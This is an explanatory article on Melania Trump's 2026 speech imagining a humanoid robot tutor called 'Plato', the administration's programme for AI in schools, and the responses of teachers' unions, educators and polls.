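# Melania Trump's proposal for humanoid robot teachers

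## What did Melania Trump propose?

On 25 March 2026 Melania Trump, the first lady of the United States, asked an audience of foreign leaders' spouses at the White House to imagine a humanoid robot teacher named "Plato". It would teach children at home and adjust its lessons to each child's pace, prior knowledge and emotional state. She showed no such machine and announced no plan to build one. The idea takes up about 120 words of a roughly 700-word speech, which the White House published in full. The passage contains several different claims, some about robots and some about how children learn, and a person could reasonably accept some and reject others.

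### The summit and the robot

She gave the speech on the second day of a summit of Fostering the Future Together, an international coalition of first spouses that she had announced at the United Nations the previous September. Her office reported in the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump’s Fostering the Future Together Assembles Leaders* (2026) that 45 nations and 28 technology organisations attended, including OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Meta, Palantir, Adobe, Google and Zoom. The delegates first met on 24 March at the State Department. According to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches Fostering the Future Together*, they discussed teaching software, AI in education, online safety and digital literacy that day. The listed topics did not include robots, and her opening remarks do not mention them.

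She did not stay for the discussion on the first day. The Washington Examiner's *Melania Trump urges global first spouses to champion youth technology and education* (2026) put her time in the room at approximately seven minutes. CNN repeated that figure a day later in its story about the robot, where it could easily be mistaken for the length of her appearance with the robot.

The robot, a Figure 03 made by the Californian company Figure, came on the 25th. Superville (2026), in *Melania Trump shares the spotlight with a robot*, reports that it and the first lady walked slowly side by side along a red carpet. She paused at the entrance to the East Room while the robot went on alone, round the panelists' table to the centre of the floor, and briefly turned its head across the audience. A female voice then thanked her for the invitation, gave the robot's name and spoke of a "historic movement"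 to empower children with technology and education. It followed with a welcome in English and ten other languages, which the Washington Examiner's *‘Figure 03’ AI robot joins Melania Trump at White House summit* lists as Bengali, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese, Hebrew, Slovene, Ukrainian and Georgian. The robot then walked back the way it had come.

In Superville's account, the robot answered no questions and gave no lesson. The visit is evidence that a Figure 03 can cross a room and deliver a short greeting, but it doesn't show whether the robot can teach. Figure had introduced the robot five months earlier for household jobs such as laundry and washing dishes.

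### What Plato combines

Plato brings together three things that exist separately, and it is easy to run them together.

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with a head, a trunk and two arms. Some can walk, such as Figure 03, while others only sit or stand and talk. The term refers only to the robot's body, not to its knowledge or its ability to explain things.

An AI tutor is software that teaches one pupil at a time and chooses its next question, hint or explanation based on that pupil's answers. Suppose a child adds one half and one quarter and writes two sixths. The software can recognise that the child has added the tops and then the bottoms, which is a common mistake, and show a picture of a cake cut into quarters. It can then set a similar sum to see whether the picture helped. A marked worksheet would only show that the answer was wrong. The software can run on a cheap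 tablet.

Personalised learning is the broadest of the three ideas and by far the oldest. It means fitting the pace, content or method of teaching to the individual pupil. It doesn't require a computer, since a teacher who gives a bored reader a harder book is already doing it. The idea was raised at the summit before Plato was mentioned. Associated Press' *Melania Trump hosts world counterparts and tech reps* quotes Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, telling the first day's session on AI that education is "no longer one size fits all".

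Plato is a humanoid robot that runs an AI tutor to deliver personalised learning. Melania Trump's office kept these parts somewhat separate in its summary of the speech, listing the use of AI to personalise learning as one "pillar" and the arrival of humanoid educators as another.

### The claims in the passage

Taken with the few sentences that lead up to it, the Plato passage makes six claims:

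1. AI will very soon move from mobile phones into humanoid robots.
2. The human shape suits such machines, because people have designed their surroundings for human bodies.
3. All of humanity's recorded knowledge is available at home.
4. Plato will adapt its lessons in real time to a student's pace, prior knowledge and "even emotional state".
5. Children will become better at critical thinking and independent reasoning.
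6. They will have more free time for friends, sport and interests outside school.

These quotations come from the published text. Her words as delivered, which appear in CBS News' *Melania Trump pitches robots as potential educators for American schoolchildren* (2026), match it almost exactly.

The forecast about phones and humanoids is hard to assess because "very soon" has no year attached and "deliver utility" could mean any useful task. The forecast could come true if robots only did household chores, such as folding towels, and never taught children to read.

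Her argument for the human shape has a similar gap. It is reasonable as an argument about moving around a home, where stairs, door handles and kitchen worktops are designed for human bodies, but a tutor can explain fractions from a tablet. To justify giving Plato a body, she would have needed a different premise, such as that children pay more attention to a physical companion than to a screen, or learn more from one, and the speech contains none.

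She made the claim about knowledge in the present tense, and it is already roughly true, except for the word "entire". Much of human writing is behind paywalls or in archives that nobody has scanned. Still, a family with an internet connection can already find Plato's dialogues in seconds. The connection doesn't give a child a reason to read them or help when the child gets stuck, so if the proposed robot, also named Plato, adds something, it has to be that kind of teaching.

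Adaptation is therefore central to the proposal, and the sentence about it covers three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Pace is the simplest, since a program can measure how long a pupil takes and wait. Prior knowledge is harder because the program has to infer it from right and wrong answers, some of which are lucky guesses or slips. Emotional state is harder still, because a child who has gone quiet may be bored, upset, tired or thinking hard, and the right response differs in each case. Her "even" suggests that she, or whoever drafted the line, knew this was the boldest part.

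Melania Trump described Plato, an imaginary robot teacher, in the future tense, but some news reports overstated her claim. The Washington Examiner wrote that the technology "can recognize students and even understand their emotions", presenting her hope for Plato as something Figure 03 or a similar robot can already do. KSL's *Robot joins Melania Trump at White House event to tout AI teachers* was more careful and called the teacher "hypothetical".

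After describing what the robot would do, Melania Trump said that children would "predictably" develop critical thinking and independent reasoning. She cited no study or trial and described no mechanism. A tutor could adapt its algebra lessons well to each pupil and raise algebra marks without improving independent reasoning. A helper that is "always patient, and always available" might even give a child fewer occasions to struggle alone, though that too would need evidence. A fair test would compare children who had used such a tutor with similar children who had not, on reasoning problems that both groups attempted without it.

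The promise of free time presumably assumes that children would learn faster and so need fewer hours. But a child who masters long division in half the usual time still has to stay in school until the afternoon unless the school shortens its day, which the speech does not propose. Any time saved would have to come from homework or private lessons, so the amount would depend on how much of either the child already had.

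### The economic argument and the caution

After the Plato passage come two sentences on safety, and then the speech turns to business. Neither Plato nor humanoids appear in it again.

She told the spouses, "Although academia is interesting, business is compelling", and urged them to bring the public and private sectors together. In her view, companies invent new technology, governments create scale and capital markets pay for distribution. She praised eight technology companies by name, but Figure was not one of them. She said the coalition is based on the theory that efficiencies from AI will improve commerce, healthcare and food security, and so lift all economies.

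She then said America must make its children the most technologically fluent and highly educated generation in the world. This, she said, would secure "long-term economic superiority", which would expand gross domestic product (the value of everything a country produces in a year), attract foreign investment and give the United States control of intellectual property, such as patents and copyrights. She called intellectual property arguably the most important asset of the future.

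The goals of lifting all economies and securing America's superiority are in some tension. They are compatible if every country gains and America gains most, but that was an odd thing to tell representatives of 45 nations. East Wing Magazine's *The First Lady, a Robot and Global Calls for Caution* noted the contrast between her outlook and the remarks of spouses from smaller countries. Her text also never explains how learning from a humanoid tutor would make children fluent in technology. A child could learn Greek history from Plato without knowing how the robot works. KSL reported that adopting AI-directed learning would itself add to America's economic superiority, but in her text that effect comes from educated children who are fluent in technology.

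Melania Trump briefly said that optimism about technology needs to be balanced with caution, and that the safety of the next generation is "always paramount". She did not name a specific danger, or any safeguard for a robot that would spend hours alone with a child and watch the child's moods. Earlier in the speech, she had asked the delegates to draft laws to protect children, but she did not say what the laws should cover.

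The other speakers were much more concrete. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Melania Trump gave the floor to Brigitte Macron, the wife of France's president and a former teacher. According to East Wing Magazine, Macron asked what the participants were doing to limit screens. She wanted no screens for children under three in places such as nurseries, no screens for children under six without an adult present, and no mobile phones before thirteen. Panama's first lady, Maricel Cohen de Mulino, asked for a digital world that puts children's safety at its centre, and Kosovo's first gentleman, Prindon Sadriu, listed cyberbullying, exploitation and violations of privacy.

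Fatima Maada Bio of Sierra Leone raised a different problem, describing children who study by candlelight and a girl who walks miles to a classroom that may have no teacher. A robot tutor like Plato would probably help most where no human teacher is available, but a family that relies on candles would have difficulty charging it.

### What the speech leaves out

The speech gave few details and did not identify a product, though news reports called it a pitch. She thanked Figure 03 as a guest but never called it Plato, and she did not suggest that Figure or any other company would make Plato. She gave no price, date or budget, and did not say who would pay, though the line about capital markets suggests private money. She spoke of "children" and "each student" without giving an age, but a robot for a five-year-old who cannot yet read would be very different from one for a sixteen-year-old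 revising calculus.

The speech also does not mention schoolteachers or use the word "teacher". The word "school" appears once, in a phrase about developing interests beyond it. That phrase suggests that children would still attend school, but it is weak evidence of what their teachers would do there.

Melania Trump asked her audience to host regional meetings, work with the private sector, widen access to technology, draft legislation, cooperate with another member nation and form committees. None of these steps involves buying a robot, testing one or paying for research on one. The Plato passage, usually called a "proposal", is closer to a picture of the future than to a plan, and nobody could estimate its cost or vote on it as it stands.

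### Home or classroom?

In her speech, Trump placed Plato only in the home. She said all that knowledge will be available "in the comfort of your home", and her office's summary calls humanoid educators "at-home tools for students". CNN, however, reported that she had offered a vision of products like Figure 03 as "permanent fixtures in American classrooms", although the word "classroom" does not appear in her speech.

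Other outlets differed on whether the robots would teach in homes or classrooms. CBS News reported that they would teach children "in their homes", although its headline mentioned schoolchildren. *Melania Trump brings humanoid robot and vision of AI classroom* (Farrant, 2026) described both a classroom led by Plato and lessons delivered at home. Eight months later, *Melania Trump details "super intelligence" initiative for American students* (Giella, 2026) again described an educator in children's homes.

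The home reading is right on the words alone, and CNN's version is at best an inference, though an understandable one. Officials from nine countries had come to present strategies for technology in their education systems. Linda McMahon, the US education secretary, sat smiling in the front row, according to KSL. Most people also associate the words "educator" and "student" with schools.

The home and classroom versions raise different objections. A family would acquire a Plato for the home, as it might hire a private tutor, and the child's teacher might never encounter it. For a classroom robot, a school district would have to pay, answer for its safety and decide what the human teacher does while it talks. Ten days after the speech, Trump (2026) wrote in *AI could improve teaching and help deliver a world-class education* that AI "is not intended to replace teachers with humanoids". This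 excludes robots as replacements for teachers but leaves open whether she would like to see them in schools as assistants.

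## How does the idea fit the administration's programme for AI in schools?

Humanoid teachers are not part of the Trump administration's programme for AI in schools, which began with an executive order eleven months before the speech in which Melania Trump described Plato. The programme consists mainly of lessons about AI, training for teachers, and software, much of which companies have promised to supply. The order does not mention robot teachers, and neither do the published terms of her international coalition or the White House releases on the September 2025 Task Force meeting and on the launch and awards of the first national student competition. The speech and the programme both include AI tutoring, which can be done without a robot.

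### The executive order of April 2025

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14277 on 23 April 2025. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct how they use their existing money and powers, but only Congress can provide new money. This order places no duties on school districts. Its text, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (Federal Register, 2025), makes it federal policy to bring AI into education where appropriate, train educators in it and introduce children to it early. The stated purpose is to develop an "AI-ready workforce" and a new generation of American innovators.

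That policy covers both teaching children about AI and using AI to teach them other things. Plato would use AI to teach ordinary subjects such as fractions. Much of the order instead concerns learning about AI and training for jobs, though several clauses cover AI as a teaching aid.

The order set deadlines of 90 or 120 days for most of its tasks, which fell on 22 July and 21 August 2025. The main ones were:

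| Who had to act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force | Plan a Presidential AI Challenge for students and educators, for agencies to hold within 12 months of the plan | 22 July |
| Task Force | Identify existing federal AI resources that could support partnerships with states and school districts | 22 July |
| Secretary of Education | Issue guidance on using federal grants to improve results with AI, including AI-based teaching materials and tutoring | 22 July |
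| Secretary of Education | Find ways for existing research programmes to help states and districts use AI | 22 July |
| Secretary of Education | Take steps to give AI priority in teacher-training grants | 21 August |
| Director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) | Take steps to give priority to research on AI in education; use existing programmes to train teachers | 21 August |
| Secretary of Agriculture | Take similar steps through 4-H, a youth organisation, and the department's network of local educators | 21 August |
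| Secretary of Labor | Seek more apprenticeships in AI-related jobs and support AI courses for high-school students | 21 August |

The clause on teacher-training grants, the most relevant one to Plato, lists four uses for the money: reducing time-consuming administrative work, improving how teachers are trained and evaluated, helping teachers of every subject include the basics of AI, and preparing some of them to teach computer science. All four presuppose a human teacher. The order's introduction likewise describes educators who use AI in their classrooms and guide students through a changing field.

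The programme comes with no new money. The order directs agencies to "existing funding vehicles", grants they already run and whatever companies offer. It applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means that Congress must have provided the funds.

The Education Department's part therefore depends on how schools may spend money they could already get. Federal education money reaches them mainly through formula grants and discretionary grants. Formula grants go to every eligible state or district in amounts set by fixed rules, based on factors such as how many poor children live there, while discretionary grants go to applicants who win a competition. Giella reports that the department has since issued guidance on how schools can get grants and other federal funding for AI projects. The department also proposed making AI a priority in its grant competitions, which would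 let it favour applications that involve AI, for instance by giving them extra points, but wouldn't increase the total funding available.

A district could perhaps argue that it can spend such a grant on a humanoid running tutoring software because this counts as AI-based tutoring. Nothing in the order rules that out, but the district would have to show that the purchase fitted the rules of the particular grant, and it could not spend the same money on human tutors or several classrooms' worth of tablets. It would be even harder to use these grants for the Plato of the speech, which teaches at home, because they go to states, districts, colleges and other organisations, and a family could not apply for one.

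### The Task Force and the company pledges

The White House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Education is responsible for carrying out the policy and coordinating the agencies. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, chairs it. The members named in the order are the secretaries of agriculture, labor, energy and education, the director of the National Science Foundation and three presidential advisers.

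The first lady's office is not on that list, but it does appear in the account by Independent Women (2025), an advocacy group whose representative attended a Task Force meeting at Melania Trump's invitation. The order allows the chair to bring in other offices, and hers presumably joined that way. A first lady cannot sign an order or award a grant, so her influence on the programme comes from her office's seat on the Task Force, her ability to bring people together, and the attention she attracts.

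She used all of these on 4 September 2025, when she hosted the Task Force's second meeting in the East Room, where Figure 03 later appeared. Her remark that "the robots are here" supplied the headline for Axios' *Melania on AI in education* (2025). No robot policy came with the remark, though in hindsight it can sound like a first hint of Plato. The White House's official announcement of the meeting, *First Lady Melania Trump Hosts a Meeting*, quotes her at some length and does not mention robots. In it, she predicted that AI would be the largest single growth category in the country during the administration, and said that leaders and parents should treat AI, at its present "primitive stage", as they would their own children, "empowering, but with watchful guidance".

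The chief executives of Google, Microsoft and IBM attended, and Sam Altman of OpenAI sat in the front row. According to Axios, nobody discussed children's safety or mental health, despite recent reports of teenagers dying by suicide after using AI chatbots. The omission was odd for a host who had championed the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent. A patient machine like Plato, which would talk to a child at home and respond to the child's feelings, would have more in common with a companion chatbot than with a maths worksheet, and would probably carry similar risks.

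By the time of that meeting, the White House had collected more than 135 pledges under the "Pledge to America's Youth", in which companies and other organisations promise resources for teaching young people about AI. These pledges are the programme's main source of new resources. The order had asked the Task Force to make use of such industry commitments. Government Executive's *Agencies and industry announce efforts to further Presidential AI Challenge* (2025) reported that agencies and companies also announced efforts to support the student competition.

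A count of pledges doesn't show their size, since a large grant and a free webinar would each count as one. Stewart's *NVIDIA Pledges AI Education Funding for K-12 Programs* describes a commitment by the chipmaker, "valued at $25 million", to adapt its training courses for professional developers for use in high schools. Two learning platforms, StudyFetch and CK-12, would rework the material, and Nvidia hoped to reach one million pupils within three years. That would come to $25 a pupil, which is enough for course material and some teacher training but far too little for a humanoid robot.

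Companies that make such pledges also stand to gain, because pupils who learn with their tools may keep using them as adults. The tools may still be good, but a school would be unwise to rely on the donor's assessment of them.

### The student competition

The Presidential AI Challenge is the part of the programme most closely tied to Melania Trump. She launched it on 26 August 2025, and the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches Nationwide Presidential AI Challenge* called it a "first step" in giving the next generation a basic understanding of AI. Students from kindergarten through high school had to complete a project that studied, developed or used an AI tool to address a problem in their community. Teachers could also enter with new ways of teaching AI or teaching with it, according to the competition's official page, *Presidential AI Challenge*.

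Six student teams, fifteen children in all, received national awards at the White House on 9 June 2026. The White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Honors America's Next Generation of Top AI Talent* lists their projects, none of which has a title that refers to a robot. A team from an intermediate school in Tennessee won with "Homework Helper", a middle-school team with "SkillUp", and a group in Virginia with an app to prevent bullying. The other winners used AI to find run-down buildings in street photographs, to identify hotel rooms for criminal investigators, and to help people with impaired sight find their way around cities.

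More than 20,000 students took part, from all 50 states and from American military schools abroad. That is respectable for a first contest, but the United States has roughly 50 million public-school pupils, so only about one in 2,500 entered. Those who did were probably already keener on technology than their classmates. The contest can help find talent and draw attention to AI, but it can't be used to measure whether AI helps an ordinary pupil learn.

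Carrie Robledo, a second-grade teacher in North Carolina who had benefited from extra federal funding through the NSF, became a national champion with "AI Insect Detectives", a project that teaches machine learning through local insects. In her project a human teaches children about AI, which is almost the reverse of the proposal for Plato, a humanoid robot that would teach children itself.

Melania Trump's remarks about the Challenge are closer to that picture than to her March speech. In January 2026, according to Giella, she said that AI can generate images and information but "only humans can generate meaning and purpose". At the June ceremony she told the winners to use AI "as a muse". In both cases the child directs AI as a tool, whereas Plato would choose the lesson and judge when the child was ready to move on. She did say in June, eleven weeks after the speech, that AI makes it possible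 to deliver "more personalized education", but she mentioned neither Plato nor humanoids. A ceremony about AI and schoolchildren would have been a natural place to mention the robot teacher if it had become an administration project by then.

### The coalition's offer to other countries

Melania Trump launched Fostering the Future Together in New York on 23 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Under the terms in the White House's invitation to foreign leaders' spouses, major technology companies agree to make their tools available to participating countries "either at no cost or very low cost". A spouse who joins publicly commits to bringing technology to children, parents and educators and to protecting young people online, and works with the national government to choose the tools. Membership is free, though each country pays its own travel and other indirect costs.

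The invitation sets no minimum for these commitments and describes no penalty for breaking them. A spouse can make them in writing or aloud. Like the pledges at home, they depend on goodwill and publicity.

The invitation to the summit at which Melania Trump introduced Plato gave delegates no reason to expect a robot teacher. Its examples of suitable policies include digital literacy programmes, training for parents and teachers, ways to report online harm, and "AI-powered tutoring tools that support teachers and educators". The tutoring tools come closest to Plato, but they are meant to support teachers. The invitation also lists "hardware and device manufacturers" as possible partners, which could include a robot company but more obviously means makers of tablets and laptops.

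The price terms also suit software much better than robots. Once a company has built a tutoring program, supplying it to another thousand children costs relatively little, whereas each additional humanoid would need motors, batteries, shipping and repairs. A company might lend a few robots as a demonstration, but it could hardly afford to give them to 45 countries.

### The Nvidia partnership in North Carolina

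Her next large step in American schools came almost six months after the speech and involved software and small computers. On 15 September 2026 she visited Mountain View Elementary School in Ashe County, in the rural north-west of North Carolina, and announced a partnership with Nvidia. PBS News' *First lady Melania Trump says kids need to learn AI 'to lead'* (2026) reported that she said there that the United States must lead on AI. The Spanish news agency EFE's *Melania Trump anuncia acuerdo con Nvidia para expandir la IA en escuelas* (2026) noted that the announcement came during a debate over the regulation and risks of AI.

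*Melania Trump anuncia alianza con NVIDIA para integrar IA en escuelas* (Estrada, 2026) reports the terms. They give 1,500 pupils in the county four years of access to StudyFetch, which was also part of Nvidia's earlier pledge. Nvidia also donates 100 Jetson Nano kits, one for every fifteen pupils. The kits are small computers that can run AI programs without sending data to a distant server.

StudyFetch is the closest thing in the programme to Plato's tutoring role, since pupils would learn with AI tools, but it works on a screen rather than through a robot. People use the Jetson kits for robotics and other AI projects, and Melania Trump asked the children to imagine new uses for the technology, including robots of their own design. Children in Ashe County may therefore build robots, but the agreement doesn't provide for robot teachers.

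Four years with 1,500 pupils would be long enough to learn something about whether the software works, but Estrada's account of the terms doesn't mention a comparison with similar children elsewhere. Without one, the county couldn't tell whether a rise in reading scores by 2030 was due to StudyFetch, a new head teacher or something else.

### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

Two weeks after the school visit, on 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal departments and agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Giella explains that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. The April 2025 order on education relies on the same section of the law. A program that recommends the next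 spelling exercise could therefore count as super intelligence. The change of name gives schools no new technology, and it can easily mislead because "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means a system far more capable than any human.

*Donald Trump's Push To Replace 'Artificial Intelligence' Reaches Melania's 2027 Student Competition* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the student competition changed its name within weeks. The government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, also applies the term "super intelligence" to policies from 2025, before the administration adopted it. The site's description of the school programme otherwise keeps its old meaning. It describes SI education as "SI literacy and training" for pupils and "the teachers who guide them".

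Melania Trump launched the 2027 Presidential SI (super-intelligence) Challenge in October 2026. Pupils again work in teams on problems in their schools and communities, but whole schools can now also take part and earn a "First Lady Seal of SI Readiness". The seal goes to schools that make rigorous progress in preparing pupils and teachers to use the technology responsibly, according to Alwihda Info's *États-Unis : Melania Trump lance le Défi présidentiel de la super-intelligence 2027* (2026). Schools can sign up until 18 December 2026 and have until 30 April 2027 to complete a series of milestones.

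With the seal, the first lady can now reward a school for changing what it does, but only with recognition. A school loses nothing by ignoring the seal. Earning it shows that a school has completed the milestones, but does not show that its pupils learn more.

Some federal money supports the new round. On 27 October the NSF invited researchers and educators who already hold particular NSF education grants to apply for extra funds for hands-on learning about SI. A robot company without such a grant could not apply for this money to pay for a classroom trial.

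The idea has gained some support in the education business. Tracy Weeks, a policy director at Instructure, which makes the widely used Canvas learning platform, told Giella that the company supports the aim of making students and teachers more comfortable with AI, but that districts are also worried about screen time and safety. Melania Trump said on Fox Business on 20 November that she uses AI for research, but that "we need to be vigilant and not believe everything" it produces. That advice is hard to reconcile with leaving the lesson to a machine, because a seven-year-old whose only tutor is Plato might not know to doubt an answer and look it up, as an adult might.

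### Who would check whether it works?

While the administration has encouraged schools to use more AI, the Education Department has shrunk from about 4,200 staff in 2024 to about 2,300 in 2026. Yet the April 2025 order gave the department three of the main tasks for schools: issuing guidance on grants, using research programmes and prioritising AI in teacher training.

A small team can do some of that work, such as writing guidance or a grant priority, which may be only a few pages long. Finding out whether an AI tutor helps children takes much longer, because somebody has to choose researchers, persuade schools to take part, and follow pupils with and without the software for a year or more. Somebody also has to check that a district spent its grant on what it promised. A department with little more than half its former staff can do less of this unless it drops other work or passes some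 of it on. Headcount is a crude measure, since contractors and other agencies can take over certain jobs, and the order asks the NSF to prioritise research on AI in education. But NSF-funded research covers only the products researchers choose to study, and it isn't a way of supervising what schools buy.

The cuts are only partly to blame for what is missing here. Even at its former size, the department did not approve teaching software before schools bought it, and federal law forbids it to direct what schools teach. States and districts have always made most of these decisions. They could hope for good evidence from the department, and the staff cuts put that at risk. A large city district may have its own specialists to test a product, but a small rural one may have to rely on the supplier's account of it.

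A humanoid tutor would need more checks than tablet software because it could fall on a child and would watch and listen as it taught. If a family bought one for the home, as Melania Trump imagined in her speech, no education authority would have a clear duty to check whether the child learned anything from it.

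## How did educators respond, and what did the administration answer?

The two national teachers' unions condemned the speech the next day, 26 March 2026, and both treated Plato as a proposal for schools. Becky Pringle, president of the larger union, the National Education Association (NEA), objected in *NEA President Becky Pringle responds to Melania Trump's push* (2026) that Melania Trump had "advocated for students to be taught by artificial intelligence", which fairly describes the Plato passage. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) went further, and its press office introduced a statement by its president, Randi Weingarten, by saying that the first lady had "launched an initiative to replace human teachers with artificial intelligence-powered robots".

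There was no such initiative, and the speech described Plato, the robot, teaching in the home. Weingarten's own accusation is harder to refute because it concerns motive. She said the first lady had "said the quiet part out loud", meaning that the administration would like robots to replace teachers, whether or not it has announced this.

Weingarten repeated the charge that day at a summit on AI held by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. She called the first lady's appearance "every parent's nightmare" and said that big technology companies want a society "led by and taught by robots", according to an NBC News report quoted in East Wing Magazine's *Teachers’ Union Leader Rebukes Melania Trump’s AI Advocacy*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) contrasted the summit with a meeting two days earlier that OpenAI and Google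 had helped pay for, where executives and officials praised AI. The union delegates had come to talk about jobs that AI might destroy, so a robot teacher was an obvious example, and they had little reason to dwell on whether it would teach in a classroom or at home.

Weingarten (2026) made her fullest case six weeks later in *Melania Trump’s robot reveals what this administration really thinks of children*, published in Fortune. She pointed to the administration's support for private-school vouchers and its dismantling of the Education Department, and argued that education is easier to sell once vendors have replaced expert teachers. These policies are real, and they show that the administration wants a smaller federal role in public schools and more private alternatives to them, but they don't show that anybody plans to put robots in classrooms.

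### Which objections apply to a tutor at home?

Some of the educators' objections depend on reading the speech as a plan to replace teachers, and others don't.

Almost everyone who objected cited the relationship between teacher and child. Pringle said that human connection "is what makes the difference". Alida Liberman, a philosopher at Southern Methodist University, made the argument more carefully in The Center Square's *Educators, Christian leaders push back on humanoids, AI teaching children*. She argued that robots would deprive children of relationships with teachers who encourage their curiosity, share a passion for the subject and correct mistakes with care. A chatbot can't do this, she said, because it has no genuine curiosity, passion or care.

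The charge that a robot deprives children of a relationship assumes that it replaces their teacher. A girl who spends the day with her teacher and then does half an hour of algebra with Plato has lost no relationship, unless Plato has replaced a human tutor or a parent who used to help. Liberman's point about care still applies when the robot only supplements a teacher, but it also applies to textbooks, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. Unlike a textbook, Plato would respond to the child's mood, so a seven-year-old could easily believe that it cared.

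Weingarten's Fortune article is strongest on the judgements that teachers make all day. A teacher in Minnesota keeps a beanbag chair at the back of her classroom because one pupil has no home and sometimes needs a safe place to rest. Another, in Kansas, steps into the hallway to help a ten-year-old calm down so that he can go back and learn. Holding every book ever written would not equip a machine to do this. But most of this work happens at school, and Melania Trump never proposed that Plato should do it. The Minnesota pupil also has no home to keep a Plato in, but Weingarten didn't raise this objection to the actual proposal.

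Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist who writes about classroom technology, told The Center Square that teachers already adapt to more than a child's performance. They can tell knowledge from a guess, read a face and sense confusion. This point does apply at home, because Plato would have to do all of that to deliver what the speech promised, and researchers can test whether a machine does. Horvath also made a far stronger claim, that nothing "lacking human biology" could ever mimic the empathetic side of education. He argued that people are biologically disposed to learn from other people. They may well be, but they also learn from books. A home tutor should also be compared with whatever help the child would otherwise get that evening, which in many homes is none, rather than with a classroom teacher, who has to adapt to a whole class at once.

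Weingarten said that the proposal "exacerbates, not just ignores" the harm that screens do to young people. That objection applies at home at least as much as at school, since Plato's lessons would come on top of the school day. A robot may not count as a screen, because one that talks and gestures needn't show videos or carry social media, but it could still use up hours that a child would have spent with friends.

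Weingarten's language is also stronger than her evidence supports. In a speech of 27 May, which appears in Education International's *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (2026), she cited Horvath's analysis of national reading and maths scores, in which scores rose for years and then turned, often sharply, towards decline after states expanded technology in schools. She acknowledged that correlation is not causation, and she also described the spread of smartphones among children, which is another possible cause of the decline.

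Both union leaders objected to the money and power that technology companies stand to gain. Pringle noted that on the day of the speech President Trump had named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of Nvidia to an advisory panel on AI. Weingarten said the "stunt" proved that the administration cares about lining billionaires' pockets. Control is a more serious worry than profit, which doesn't make a product bad and has always been part of schoolbook publishing. The worry is probably greater at home, because a family would mostly have to take what the company supplied, while a school board can examine a tutor's lessons and cancel the contract.

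Pringle's complaint that the administration is "sidelining educators, parents, and communities" is about schools. Teachers have a good claim to be heard on what happens in their classrooms, but a much weaker one on what a family buys to use at home. Parents are the ones to consult about a home tutor, and they could decline to buy it.

### What the unions want from AI

Neither union rejects AI. Pringle said in the same statement that AI could improve learning and support educators, as long as schools use it with strong safeguards for safety, privacy and the environment. She also wanted educators to guide how it is used, and wanted it to help them rather than replace them.

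The AFT trains teachers to use AI. Its National Academy for AI Instruction held its first training session on 18 March, a week before the speech, at the New York headquarters of the United Federation of Teachers. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers (Vilcarino, 2026, *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?*). Its partners are OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI and Microsoft also attended Melania Trump's summit, so the union can hardly object in principle to working with such companies. Weingarten's answer is that teachers have to be in charge. Speaking about the agreement with Microsoft, she said the union wanted them "to be in the driver's seat" (Grabien, *Randi Weingarten Details Agreement with Microsoft*).

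In the May speech, which she gave at the National Press Club in Washington, she turned this into a ten-point plan. "I'm not calling for an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire," she said, referring to the cheap laptops that many American schools hand out. Several of the points are strict all the same:

- no screens up to the end of second grade (about age eight), except for a compelling reason such as a pupil's special needs;
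- no AI that pupils use themselves in elementary schools, and supervision by educators wherever older pupils use it;
- a total ban, until at least age 16, on "social companion" chatbots, which she defined as programs that simulate human relationships;
- a safety and privacy standard that companies must meet before they can supply schools;
- independent research on AI and screens, without money from the industries whose products the researchers study;
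- a tax on large technology companies.

The remaining points concern active learning, basic skills, pupils' well-being, teachers' say over technology and school funding.

Most of the plan covers schools and would not affect a home tutor. The ban on companion chatbots might, because Plato would both teach and console, and a regulator would have to decide whether it was mainly a teacher or a companion. The proposed research would support whichever side is right.

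### Teachers and their pupils

Sari Beth Rosenberg, who has taught history in New York City for more than two decades, asked her high-school students whether humanoid robots should replace their teachers. Every one of them said no, she reports in *Melania Told Us a Robot Can Replace Teachers. My Students Disagree* (Rosenberg, 2026). They said a robot can't read the room or share something from its own life that makes a pupil feel less alone. They also asked who would control what it taught, which is a good question about a home tutor too. None of them wanted to get rid of AI, and they were happy for teachers to use it for grading, extra support or personalised learning.

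One class is a small sample, and these students were answering a teacher who had an obvious stake in the result. The AFT first published the piece. She also asked about replacing teachers, and some students might have said yes if she had asked whether they would like a patient helper for their homework.

Support from educators is harder to find. Kali Fontanilla, a credentialed educator who writes for the conservative Capital Research Center, preferred a robot to a teacher who brings political activism into class, but this is more a complaint about some teachers than a case for robots. Steve Gruber, a conservative broadcaster, relayed unnamed supporters' argument that classroom robots would reduce workloads. Teachers may already be getting that benefit from AI without a robot. Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (2026) reports that 62% of teachers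 use AI for their work, and that 69% of those who do find it makes them more productive and efficient.

### What do the polls show?

The most relevant poll predates the speech. In October and November 2025, a polling firm questioned 9,000 adults and 9,000 children aged 8 to 18 in nine countries, including the United States, for Hexagon, a technology company with an interest in industrial robots. Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026) reports that only 39% of adults were comfortable with robots helping in classrooms, compared with 63% for factories and warehouses. Slightly more people preferred a machine-like robot (28%) than a human-like one (22%), the kind Melania Trump proposed. But 60% of the children wanted an assistant to help them understand school lessons, though an app might have pleased them just as much.

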